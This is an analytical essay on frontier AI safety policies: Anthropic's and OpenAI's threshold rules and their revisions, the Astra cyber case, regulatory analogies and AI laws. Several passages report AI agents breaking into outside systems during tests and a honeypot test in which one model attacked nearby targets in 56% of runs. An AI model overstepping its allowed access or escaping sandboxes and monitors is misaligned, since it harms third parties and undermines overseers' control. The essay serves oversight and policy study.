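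The researchers then modeled how the regulator chose its targets, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental finding that extra random inspections did little.

Inspectors' judgment also had consequences. In a typical exchange from the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, officials inspected a factory in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The factory installed new equipment 16 days later. Inspectors returned and found the improvement inadequate, and officials ordered the factory to close again in May. They lifted the order in June after the factory changed its production process.

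This is good evidence for flexible judgment, but only for letting independent inspectors decide where to look while the pollution limits stay fixed. The inspectors did not own the factories and had no products to sell. The German banks had discretion over the risk estimate that determined their own costs, so it isn't surprising that discretion worked out differently there.

The closest equivalent for AI would be an outside reviewer free to choose which models, tests and internal projects to examine. It is harder for a company to prepare for an expert who follows up on whatever looks suspicious than for a fixed checklist. The reviewer would also need something like the power to close a factory. METR, for example, can publish criticism but can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

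The threefold advantage probably doesn't carry over to AI. The board oversaw thousands of factories and had years of experience with many of them, whereas there are only a few frontier AI companies and their models keep changing. Even in Gujarat, the regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers thought better monitoring would reduce emissions further. AI reviewers could choose most of their work by judgment and a small part at random, to check whether they are looking in the right places.

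### Regulators in a hurry

Independent regulators can still face some kinds of pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for its promise to review most new drugs by a deadline. The deadline was usually 12 months at first and later ten, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

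Once drug reviewers had deadlines, they began approving many drugs just before time ran out. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to receive it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of almost twelve. Before the deadline existed, approvals were less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

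Researchers disagree about whether this made drugs less safe. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline were later withdrawn by the FDA or given a "black box" warning, the agency's strongest, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter accepted that they had missed four or five warnings but said that the agency's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

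Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the researchers wrongly included four of the 13, the first rate would fall from 15% to about 10%. Disputes over a few warnings could considerably change the estimated effect.

The 2012 study examined a longer period and accounted for other differences between drugs, such as the disease they treated. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added these factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was disinterested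 by then.

Later evidence makes the link somewhat more plausible. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. About 18.6% came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the difference was greatest for the approvals that regulators had rushed most.

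Deadlines are fixed rules, but unlike gates they require an answer by a certain date. The drug studies are therefore poor evidence against gates. They count more against the third position, which relies on fixed review dates.

Holding a model back when reviewers can't agree in time may not stop them from rushing. Companies already needed FDA approval to sell a new drug, but the agency's reviewers still rushed, probably because it could lose fees if it missed too many deadlines. An AI company would also have to let its reviewers extend a review without risking their budgets, bonuses or careers.

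Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurred in the last stages of a review, when officials had too little time to work out warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks. AI companies could make the same mistake, because they often assess safeguards after testing a model's capabilities. If the tests take longer than expected and the launch date stays the same, the safeguards get less attention.

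A company can't avoid the problem just by having no formal deadline. Cohen and colleagues found the December surge even where regulators had no explicit quotas or end-of-year incentives, and they attribute it to informal targets that regulators set for themselves. For AI companies, product launches, rivals' announcements and financial quarters could act as informal deadlines. If they disclosed when they first planned to release each model and when its safety review ended, outsiders could see how often the review finished just in time.

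## What companies did when thresholds came near

Frontier AI companies have publicly described only a handful of decisions about models near a capability threshold, whereas researchers have been able to compare more than a thousand decisions by drug regulators. In the two clearest AI cases, Anthropic's in May 2025 and OpenAI's in August 2026, the company acted without waiting for proof of a danger because it could no longer rule one out. Each company's policy was to err on the side of caution, but its own staff judged how much doubt was too much and which safeguards were enough.

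### Anthropic turns on its stronger safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it turned on its level 3 protections for the first time. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model could do so.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, gave the company two ways to release a model. It could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, in which case level 2 protections were enough. Or it could put level 3 protections in place and confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones. The policy described the second route as one for models that had passed a threshold, and did not mention models that might have. But Anthropic could not use the first route if it was unsure whether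 a model had passed a threshold, so it would need level 3 protections to release that model.

Anthropic might have handled the same evidence differently under a policy built on preset tests. Suppose the pass mark on a weapons test is 50% and a model scores 45%. Under a preset test, the model stays at level 2. But if the company has to argue that the model is far from the threshold, someone can object that 45% is close, or that the test leaves out important skills. Anthropic had dropped its preset tests in October 2024, which gave it more discretion but made it responsible for showing that the risk was low.

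The company had published a non-binding plan for the safeguards that same month. Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls would give carefully vetted partners different limits from the general public.
- Classifiers would check requests and answers as users made them.
- A cheap model would scan conversations afterward and send suspicious ones to a stronger model.
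- A response team would find and repair jailbreaks that got past the other layers.

The company planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to authorize access and by planting fake weights that would reveal an intruder. These plans were not binding, so engineers could change the design, but the company still had to have adequate protection.

Anthropic also changed two rules shortly before it released Opus 4. On March 31, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had a model at the level below. On May 14, eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

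Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that the danger in biology came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This may well be right, and Karnofsky has described how staff disagreed about what the old wording covered. But because Anthropic settled the question only days before it had to meet the standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company clarified the requirement or lowered it to a level it could meet.

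The safeguards were ready when the model was, so Anthropic never had to choose between delaying a release and breaking its policy. The episode is good evidence that a written threshold can make a company prepare, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have delayed the release if the safeguards hadn't been ready.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

The table sorts the main changes since the 2023 policy. Some of them could go in more than one column.

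| Version | Looser | Tighter | Clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | No preset tests; up to six months between evaluations instead of three; no fixed sixfold buffer; less specific safeguards | A threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; advice from outside experts | Which attackers level 3 security must stop |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for substantial help to state weapons programs | The AI research threshold, now split in two |
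| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of rivals | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | Which measures the company plans alone and which it recommends to the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | | What "doubling" AI progress means; the company's freedom to pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
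| 3.3, May 2026 | | | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; when the company must analyze a single model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only 200 or more employees, not all regular staff, must see the full Risk Report | The company must disclose each redaction | The AI research threshold again |

Anthropic mostly loosened its rules about tests and safeguards and tightened its rules about reporting and review. It said it made the 2024 changes because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and because the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Both reasons illustrate the argument that fixed methods go out of date when capabilities change quickly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, however, it mainly cited competition.

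In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model able to pass its 2023 policy's test of self-copying did not need level 3 protections. Under the new version of the policy, passing the test led only to further evaluation and faster work on safeguards. This case fits Karnofsky's warning about binding promises, although Anthropic benefited from the change and also judged for itself whether the original gate had been too cautious.

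*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside analysis of the 2024 version, describes a less visible change. The 2023 policy used the word "containment," which covered both a model escaping and a person stealing it, though the policy did little about escape at level 3. The 2024 version referred only to security. This change seems more important now that both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported, in 2026, that their models broke into outside systems during tests.

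Anthropic's review of its policy's first year shows how precise rules can expose a company's mistakes. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some of the tasks its policy named for testing autonomy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

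Omitting the techniques matters most for safety, because it can make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track the missing techniques, but it dealt with the late evaluations and the missing buffer partly by relaxing the rules. Even if its reasons were sound, the new wording made such lapses harder to identify, because it is much harder to tell when a company has failed to "match expected efforts" of attackers than when it has missed a three-month deadline by three days.

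### A research threshold rewritten four times

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. It changed the wording again in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of its policy.

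A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to speed up further. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

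Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on some capability scale, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 12. To meet the company's threshold, progress would have to reach 24 points a year. Now suppose easy improvements run out, so that human researchers alone would manage only 5 points a year, but AI tools keep the rate at 12. AI has more than doubled the pace people could manage alone, but progress is still below the threshold.

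Anthropic excluded this case on purpose because it wants to detect when AI improvements become self-reinforcing, and a steady rate might stay steady. The exclusion makes sense if runaway progress is the only concern, but in the example AI would be responsible for more than half the company's progress, and people might already find it hard to check the work. Anthropic acknowledges that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

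The July revision took effect a week before July 15, the date METR used when it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. The revision did not put the threshold out of reach, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic meant it to. Still, when a company repeatedly redefines a threshold as its models approach it, its decisions become difficult to judge.

Anthropic also handles doubt differently now. In May 2025, it brought in stronger safeguards because it was unsure whether a model had crossed the biology threshold. In February 2026, despite doubt about the research threshold, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, so the policy did not require a written argument about misaligned models. Readers got much of the same information only because the company had separately promised a sabotage report.

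The same was true in November, when the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," as Zinner quotes it. Under the May 2025 standard, that uncertainty could have been enough to trigger the stricter requirements for "highly capable" models.

At the end of that month, Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused general releases, which went further than its threshold rules had ever required. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and hoped to "formalize" them over time. On December 2, the company's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic therefore appears to have paused releases at its own discretion, and it can resume them the same way.

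### OpenAI redraws its categories

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion as well as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept strict thresholds only for risks that met five criteria. A risk had to be plausible, measurable and severe. It also had to be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm had to be immediate or impossible to repair.

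Persuasion didn't meet the criteria, so OpenAI moved it to its ordinary product rules. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a new group of "research categories," which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It divided autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement kept its thresholds, while a model's ability to work alone for long periods and its ability to copy itself and adapt became research categories.

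Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that some problems of persuasion need a societal response but thought OpenAI should still watch for them. The old framework had defined a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Since April 2025, a model with that ability would not have crossed any of the framework's thresholds.

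The new version was stricter in other ways. It required safeguards against misbehavior by any model with High cyber ability that OpenAI used widely internally, whereas the old framework had given misaligned models one sentence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this change and found the structure more sensible. But it criticized the biology threshold for leaving open whether a model must help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand. It also noted that OpenAI had promised independent audits in 2023 and ignored the promise. The 2025 text offered outside evaluation only when the company thought it was warranted, a commitment the essay called weaker but more honest.

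OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, but the requirement itself was only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" them. This version of the framework also added the escape clause that applies if a rival releases a model without safeguards, though OpenAI did not publicly invoke it in its decision about Astra.

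### Twenty-seven days with Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. At that level, the framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

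On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. The company tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, and Fortune also linked the pause to the framework's commitment. OpenAI's actions only partly matched the framework's text. The company stopped less than the framework's halt would have, but it acted on weaker evidence than the halt required, because it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. The framework did clearly call for extra safeguards during development if the company forecast that a model would become Critical.

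By August 18, OpenAI had completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other activities were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On September 1, it formally designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser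 and operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards already reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model two days later and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The halt in the framework never clearly took effect, because OpenAI had not declared the model Critical before September 1 and by then considered the safeguards sufficient.

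A company could exploit this arrangement by postponing the formal designation until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's public record doesn't show that it did this, and three and a half weeks is a plausible time for careful testing. OpenAI also took important precautions before making the designation. But a stricter rule could treat "cannot rule out" as "Critical" from the first day, so that whether development had to stop wouldn't depend on when the company made the designation.

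The release decision depended heavily on judgment. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so it let through about a fifth as many. But the 2025 framework had not said what refusal rate would be enough for a Critical model, so nobody outside the company could check the result against a standard set beforehand.

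### The breach that no threshold caught

Some of OpenAI's pauses that summer began with an accident during a cybersecurity test, when AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were running on another unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra.

Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped its research systems from letting frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure route fairly quickly, then reviewed each activity separately. The pause did not follow from a finding that a model had reached a capability threshold. The framework called for OpenAI to review its safeguards if they seemed not to work, but not to pause after an incident.

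The cause of the later two-week training pause is less clear. In August OpenAI mentioned both the breach and the finding about Astra, and Fortune quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." In September OpenAI said the pause followed the breach and was meant to make its training systems more secure. None of these accounts describes the pause as the automatic result of a model crossing a threshold.

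The framework had warned of part of the danger in 2025, saying that models with strong cyber skills might get around the isolated environments and monitoring meant to restrain them. But its safeguards against such behavior applied to large-scale internal use, and OpenAI had not monitored every test or training run in which models used tools.

Testing can be especially risky because evaluators deliberately use versions of a model that rarely refuse. According to OpenAI, later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but they were not in place during testing, when the model was most dangerous. A gate that only controls release would not have helped, because it does not cover testing.

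OpenAI later turned the incident into a test. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model that recognized the trap would also have avoided the targets.

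Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic afterward found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's main procedural response was its rule for pausing suspicious activities within 30 minutes, which applies whether or not a model has reached a new threshold.

### The framework OpenAI promised

OpenAI released Astra without the framework update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical. In August it had said the update would bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and release.

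OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* page listings between October 7 and November 9 include posts on a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and a revised specification of how models should behave, but no new framework. The closest substitute is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It explains how the company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them when employees use them, and protects against misuse after release.

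That explanation covers the stages at which the summer's problems occurred, but it describes current practice and does not commit OpenAI to the same practice for future models. OpenAI has continued to release successors to Astra without publishing the revised rules. Its safeguards may have improved faster than the document. That would be good for safety in the short run, but outsiders would still have an outdated standard for judging the next decision.

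### An early warning at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels so that the company can respond before a model becomes seriously dangerous. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google disclosed that the model had passed the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself. The company thought later versions might reach it within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

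The framework prompted a response, but Google's evaluators decided the model was still below the critical level, and its staff decided what the response should include. This burdened the company much less than holding back a model would have. Google's newer Tracked Capability Levels develop the same idea.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the policy required | What the company did | Rule or judgment |
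|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025, cyber | A response to an early warning | Sped up work on safeguards | A rule prompted action; judgment decided its content |
| Anthropic, May 2025, biology | Stronger safeguards unless the model was clearly below the threshold | Turned on level 3 protections | A rule, after a judgment about the evidence |
| Anthropic, February 2026, AI research | A written argument about misalignment if the model crossed the threshold | Decided that it had not, but published a sabotage report | Judgment about the threshold; a separate promise for the report |
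| OpenAI, summer 2026, Hugging Face breach | A review of safeguards, but no set pause | Stopped risky research activities and later paused some training | Judgment after an incident |
| OpenAI, August 2026, Astra | Extra safeguards if it forecast Critical ability; a halt at Critical until it had specified safeguards | Paused the work that did not meet new security requirements | A rule prompted action; judgment decided how much to stop |
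| OpenAI, September 2026, Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk | Released the model with limits on its cyber abilities | Mostly judgment |
| Anthropic, November 2026, new models | No automatic pause under the rules it cited | Paused general releases | Judgment |

Seven decisions at three companies are too few to show whether rules or judgment works better. They also aren't independent, since two of OpenAI's pauses overlapped and the same people probably worked on both.

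Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A company may publish a detailed account when it takes an impressive precaution and say much less when it narrowly decides that none is needed. Calling a model dangerous can also advertise its capabilities. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a partial exception, because the reviewers saw confidential evidence and sometimes disagreed with the company.

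Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without their policies. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security after the Hugging Face breach even without a Critical threshold. Still, its account lets us roughly separate the effects of the breach from those of the threshold. The first restrictions on running models came right after the breach, while the finding on August 7 led the company to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The threshold therefore seems to have led to at least one specific safeguard, although worried engineers might have proposed it anyway.

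The record also includes no case of the hardest test for a fixed gate, in which a company has a finished, valuable model, knows its safeguards will take many months, and has a rival close behind. Anthropic's protections were ready in May 2025, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its warning. Anthropic's current pause could lengthen, but because it is voluntary, even a year's delay would be stronger evidence of its leaders' judgment than of the strength of its written rules.

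## Who may change the rules, and what does the law fix?

A written rule offers more protection than a voluntary pause, but only while the company keeps it. The three positions disagree most sharply about how easy it should be to revise the rules. Supporters of fixed gates want revision to be slow and difficult, so that a company can't drop a rule just as it becomes burdensome, while supporters of flexible judgment want it to be easy, so that mistakes don't last. Under the third position, a company could change its tests and safeguards freely but would need to follow a set procedure to change anything else.

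### How companies revise their policies

The table compares Anthropic's procedure for its voluntary policy with the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties.

| | Anthropic's voluntary policy | OpenAI's legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, any of several named officials, or other executives |
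| Who approves it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department runs the process, and two boards oversee material changes |
| Notice | On or before the day it takes effect | Within 30 days after a material change |
| Record | A log of the differences from the previous version | A log of material changes and the reasons for them |

Anthropic has to consult the Trust but doesn't need its agreement. OpenAI sends material changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight," but doesn't state whether either can reject them.

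Rules can also change without a revision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and approves decisions about models. A new interpretation doesn't need the board's approval, though it can alter what a rule requires as much as new wording would. The officer would presumably decide, for instance, whether the company's November declaration about automated research means that outsiders must review its next Risk Report.

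OpenAI has made only one visible change to its voluntary Preparedness Framework since December 2023. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, 23 months after the first version. Whatever approvals Google requires internally, California law now requires all three companies, at a minimum, to publish and justify material changes.

### Anthropic's tempo

Anthropic took almost 13 months, from September 2023 to October 2024, to first revise its policy. The next three revisions came at intervals of 167, 44 and 286 days, ending with version 3.0 in February 2026. Four more followed at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. A model that Anthropic began developing in mid-February and finished in mid-July would have come under six versions of the policy. Three of the last four revisions changed the wording of a capability threshold.

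Revision then stopped. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version as current, 147 days after it took effect. If capability advances had been driving the revisions, there should have been more in the autumn, when the company told investors that it had met its research threshold. The spring flurry of revisions looks more like corrections to a new draft. Anthropic made the April clarifications after readers pointed out unclear wording.

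### Learning or erosion

A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly designed or because it finds the rule inconvenient. The new wording can be identical either way, so outsiders have to look at the circumstances to tell which reason applied.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it concluded from the requirements it had missed that it needed to make its policies more flexible and track its compliance better. Better tracking clearly counts as learning from those failures. More flexibility is harder to judge, because a company that has just broken a rule has an obvious reason to prefer a looser one. The change would be more convincing if Anthropic had followed the rule and found that it made testing worse before relaxing it.

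A change made before anyone knows which model it will affect is less suspicious than one made days before a release. A change is also less suspicious if the company replaces the old rule with something that serves the same purpose, or if the company sometimes tightens rules to its own disadvantage. None of these signs is conclusive, since a company may discover a real mistake in a rule shortly before a release.

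A company could make changes to its rules easier to judge by stating beforehand what would justify them. For example, it might promise to lengthen the interval between tests only if four rounds in a row found nothing that a slower schedule would have missed. If it lengthened the interval without that evidence, everyone could see that it had another reason.

Small changes to a policy can add up without attracting attention. Suppose a policy allows a misuse filter to miss 1% of dangerous requests, and each revision raises the permitted rate by 15%. After five revisions the rate is 1% × 1.15⁵, or about 2.0%, double the original.

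A good record makes this easier to catch. Anthropic logs changes to its policy and publishes marked-up comparisons for some versions. It also archives the safety goals it has completed or substantially modified, with their original wording and target dates, so readers can check whether a goal became easier. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report, including both revised thresholds.

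The log gives the least information about the biggest change, version 3.0. Its two-sentence entry describes a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation. In May, Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0 or 3.0. Such a comparison may be of little use when a company rewrites the whole text, but without one, readers have to work out for themselves which promises have disappeared.

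Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures. They could catch a late report or a missing approval, but they don't assess whether a new threshold is too weak.

### What the laws require

Three legal texts now govern how companies write and change these policies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
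|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | An optional way to meet duties that have applied since August 2, 2025 |
| What the company publishes | How it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds and safeguards | How it "handles" the same ten, "in detail" | A summary of a "state-of-the-art" framework, where needed |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
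| Changes | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | The same | Log every update, with how and why it was made |
| Reassessment | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses those thresholds, as well as the tests and safeguards. The section does not require it to stop training or withhold a model at any particular capability level. Committee staff at the California State Assembly wrote that an earlier version did not "prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. Legislators later removed a requirement for independent audits, according to another Assembly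 analysis.

California doesn't require advance notice of a change either. A company could apparently drop a gate on March 1, release a model on March 2 that the gate would have stopped, and publish its justification on March 31. It couldn't hide the decision entirely, because by the time it releases a new model it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and what it did to follow its framework. But it could wait until after the release to explain why it dropped the gate.

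New York's law is nearly the same in these respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." The legislature then brought it closer to California's. New York's law still differs by giving a new office within the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, which could let officials require more detail without waiting for another law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires the office to recommend any necessary updates to the law every year from 2028.

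The European Code specifies more of what the policy must contain. As set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must define and justify tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which could help it start work on safeguards in time.

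Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The Code fixes the order of these steps but leaves each company to choose and justify its own standard of acceptable risk. This approach is close to the third position. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. A summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the framework as a dynamic document.

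### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each separated their voluntary policy from the documents they use to comply with the law. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the measures it considers most important instead of listing every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while California law defines the term.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the voluntary Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because of the law, the new framework also includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the voluntary framework a year earlier and decided to handle it elsewhere. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

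The split affects which promises the state can enforce. OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under California law, so the duty to comply applies most clearly to that one. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but doesn't repeat the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI can therefore break or rewrite that commitment, its strictest gate, with less legal risk.

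The voluntary framework may still have some legal force. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI claimed to be observing the halt while continuing to train the model, it could break the law without violating its legal framework. The legal framework also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. A court might have to decide how much of the voluntary framework that reference makes part of the legal one.

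When a company has separate legal and voluntary documents, it risks a penalty for breaking the legal one, so it has a reason to promise only what it is sure to do there. Its voluntary promises can be more ambitious and specific, but they are also easier to abandon. If the law applied equally to both documents, the company might remove its most ambitious goals. Separating the documents lets it keep those goals, but readers may assume that the law enforces them.

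### Does the law reward vague promises?

Requiring companies to follow their own policies seems to penalize them for being precise. A three-day delay like Anthropic's in 2024 breaks a promise to test models every three months, but probably not a promise to test them "regularly." Lawyers who want to avoid a violation would advise the vaguer wording, even though it tells the public less.

The fines themselves give companies only a small reason to take that advice. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate, and explicitly counts a company's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above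 $500 million. A company at that minimum takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours and $3 million in just over two days. Such fines are unlikely to make it write a vaguer policy or delay a valuable release. An investigation or the publicity might cost it more than the fine.

Vague wording also carries legal risks. Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards suggests that someone eventually has to decide what a general phrase means. If a company promises safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk, an attorney general could argue that a filter that missed a third of dangerous requests was not sufficient. A company that promised to block 95% of them and did so could defend itself much more easily. Some companies may therefore prefer precise promises, provided they are easy to keep.

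That reply is weaker than it looks, because a precise promise can still demand little. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" has the same limitation, since a company could explain at length how it applies a very permissive threshold. The European standard is harder to satisfy this way because signatories have to justify their criteria and keep up with the state of the art.

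The duty to justify material changes also makes it harder for a company to quietly replace precise wording with vague wording. But it does not help if the policy was vague from the start, and the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. The filter in the earlier example could become twice as permissive through changes that the company considered too small to need justification.

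Anthropic and OpenAI had already moved to more general wording by the time California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so the laws may reinforce this shift but didn't start it.

### Keeping the law up to date

Lawmakers also face the problem of how to revise their rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, advised California to build in ways to adapt legal thresholds over time and warned that early design choices can shape policy for years. SB 53 followed the report in favoring disclosure over detailed controls.

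Their advice concerned the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. They recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. The advice doesn't directly address the capability thresholds in companies' policies, but the same reasoning applies to them.

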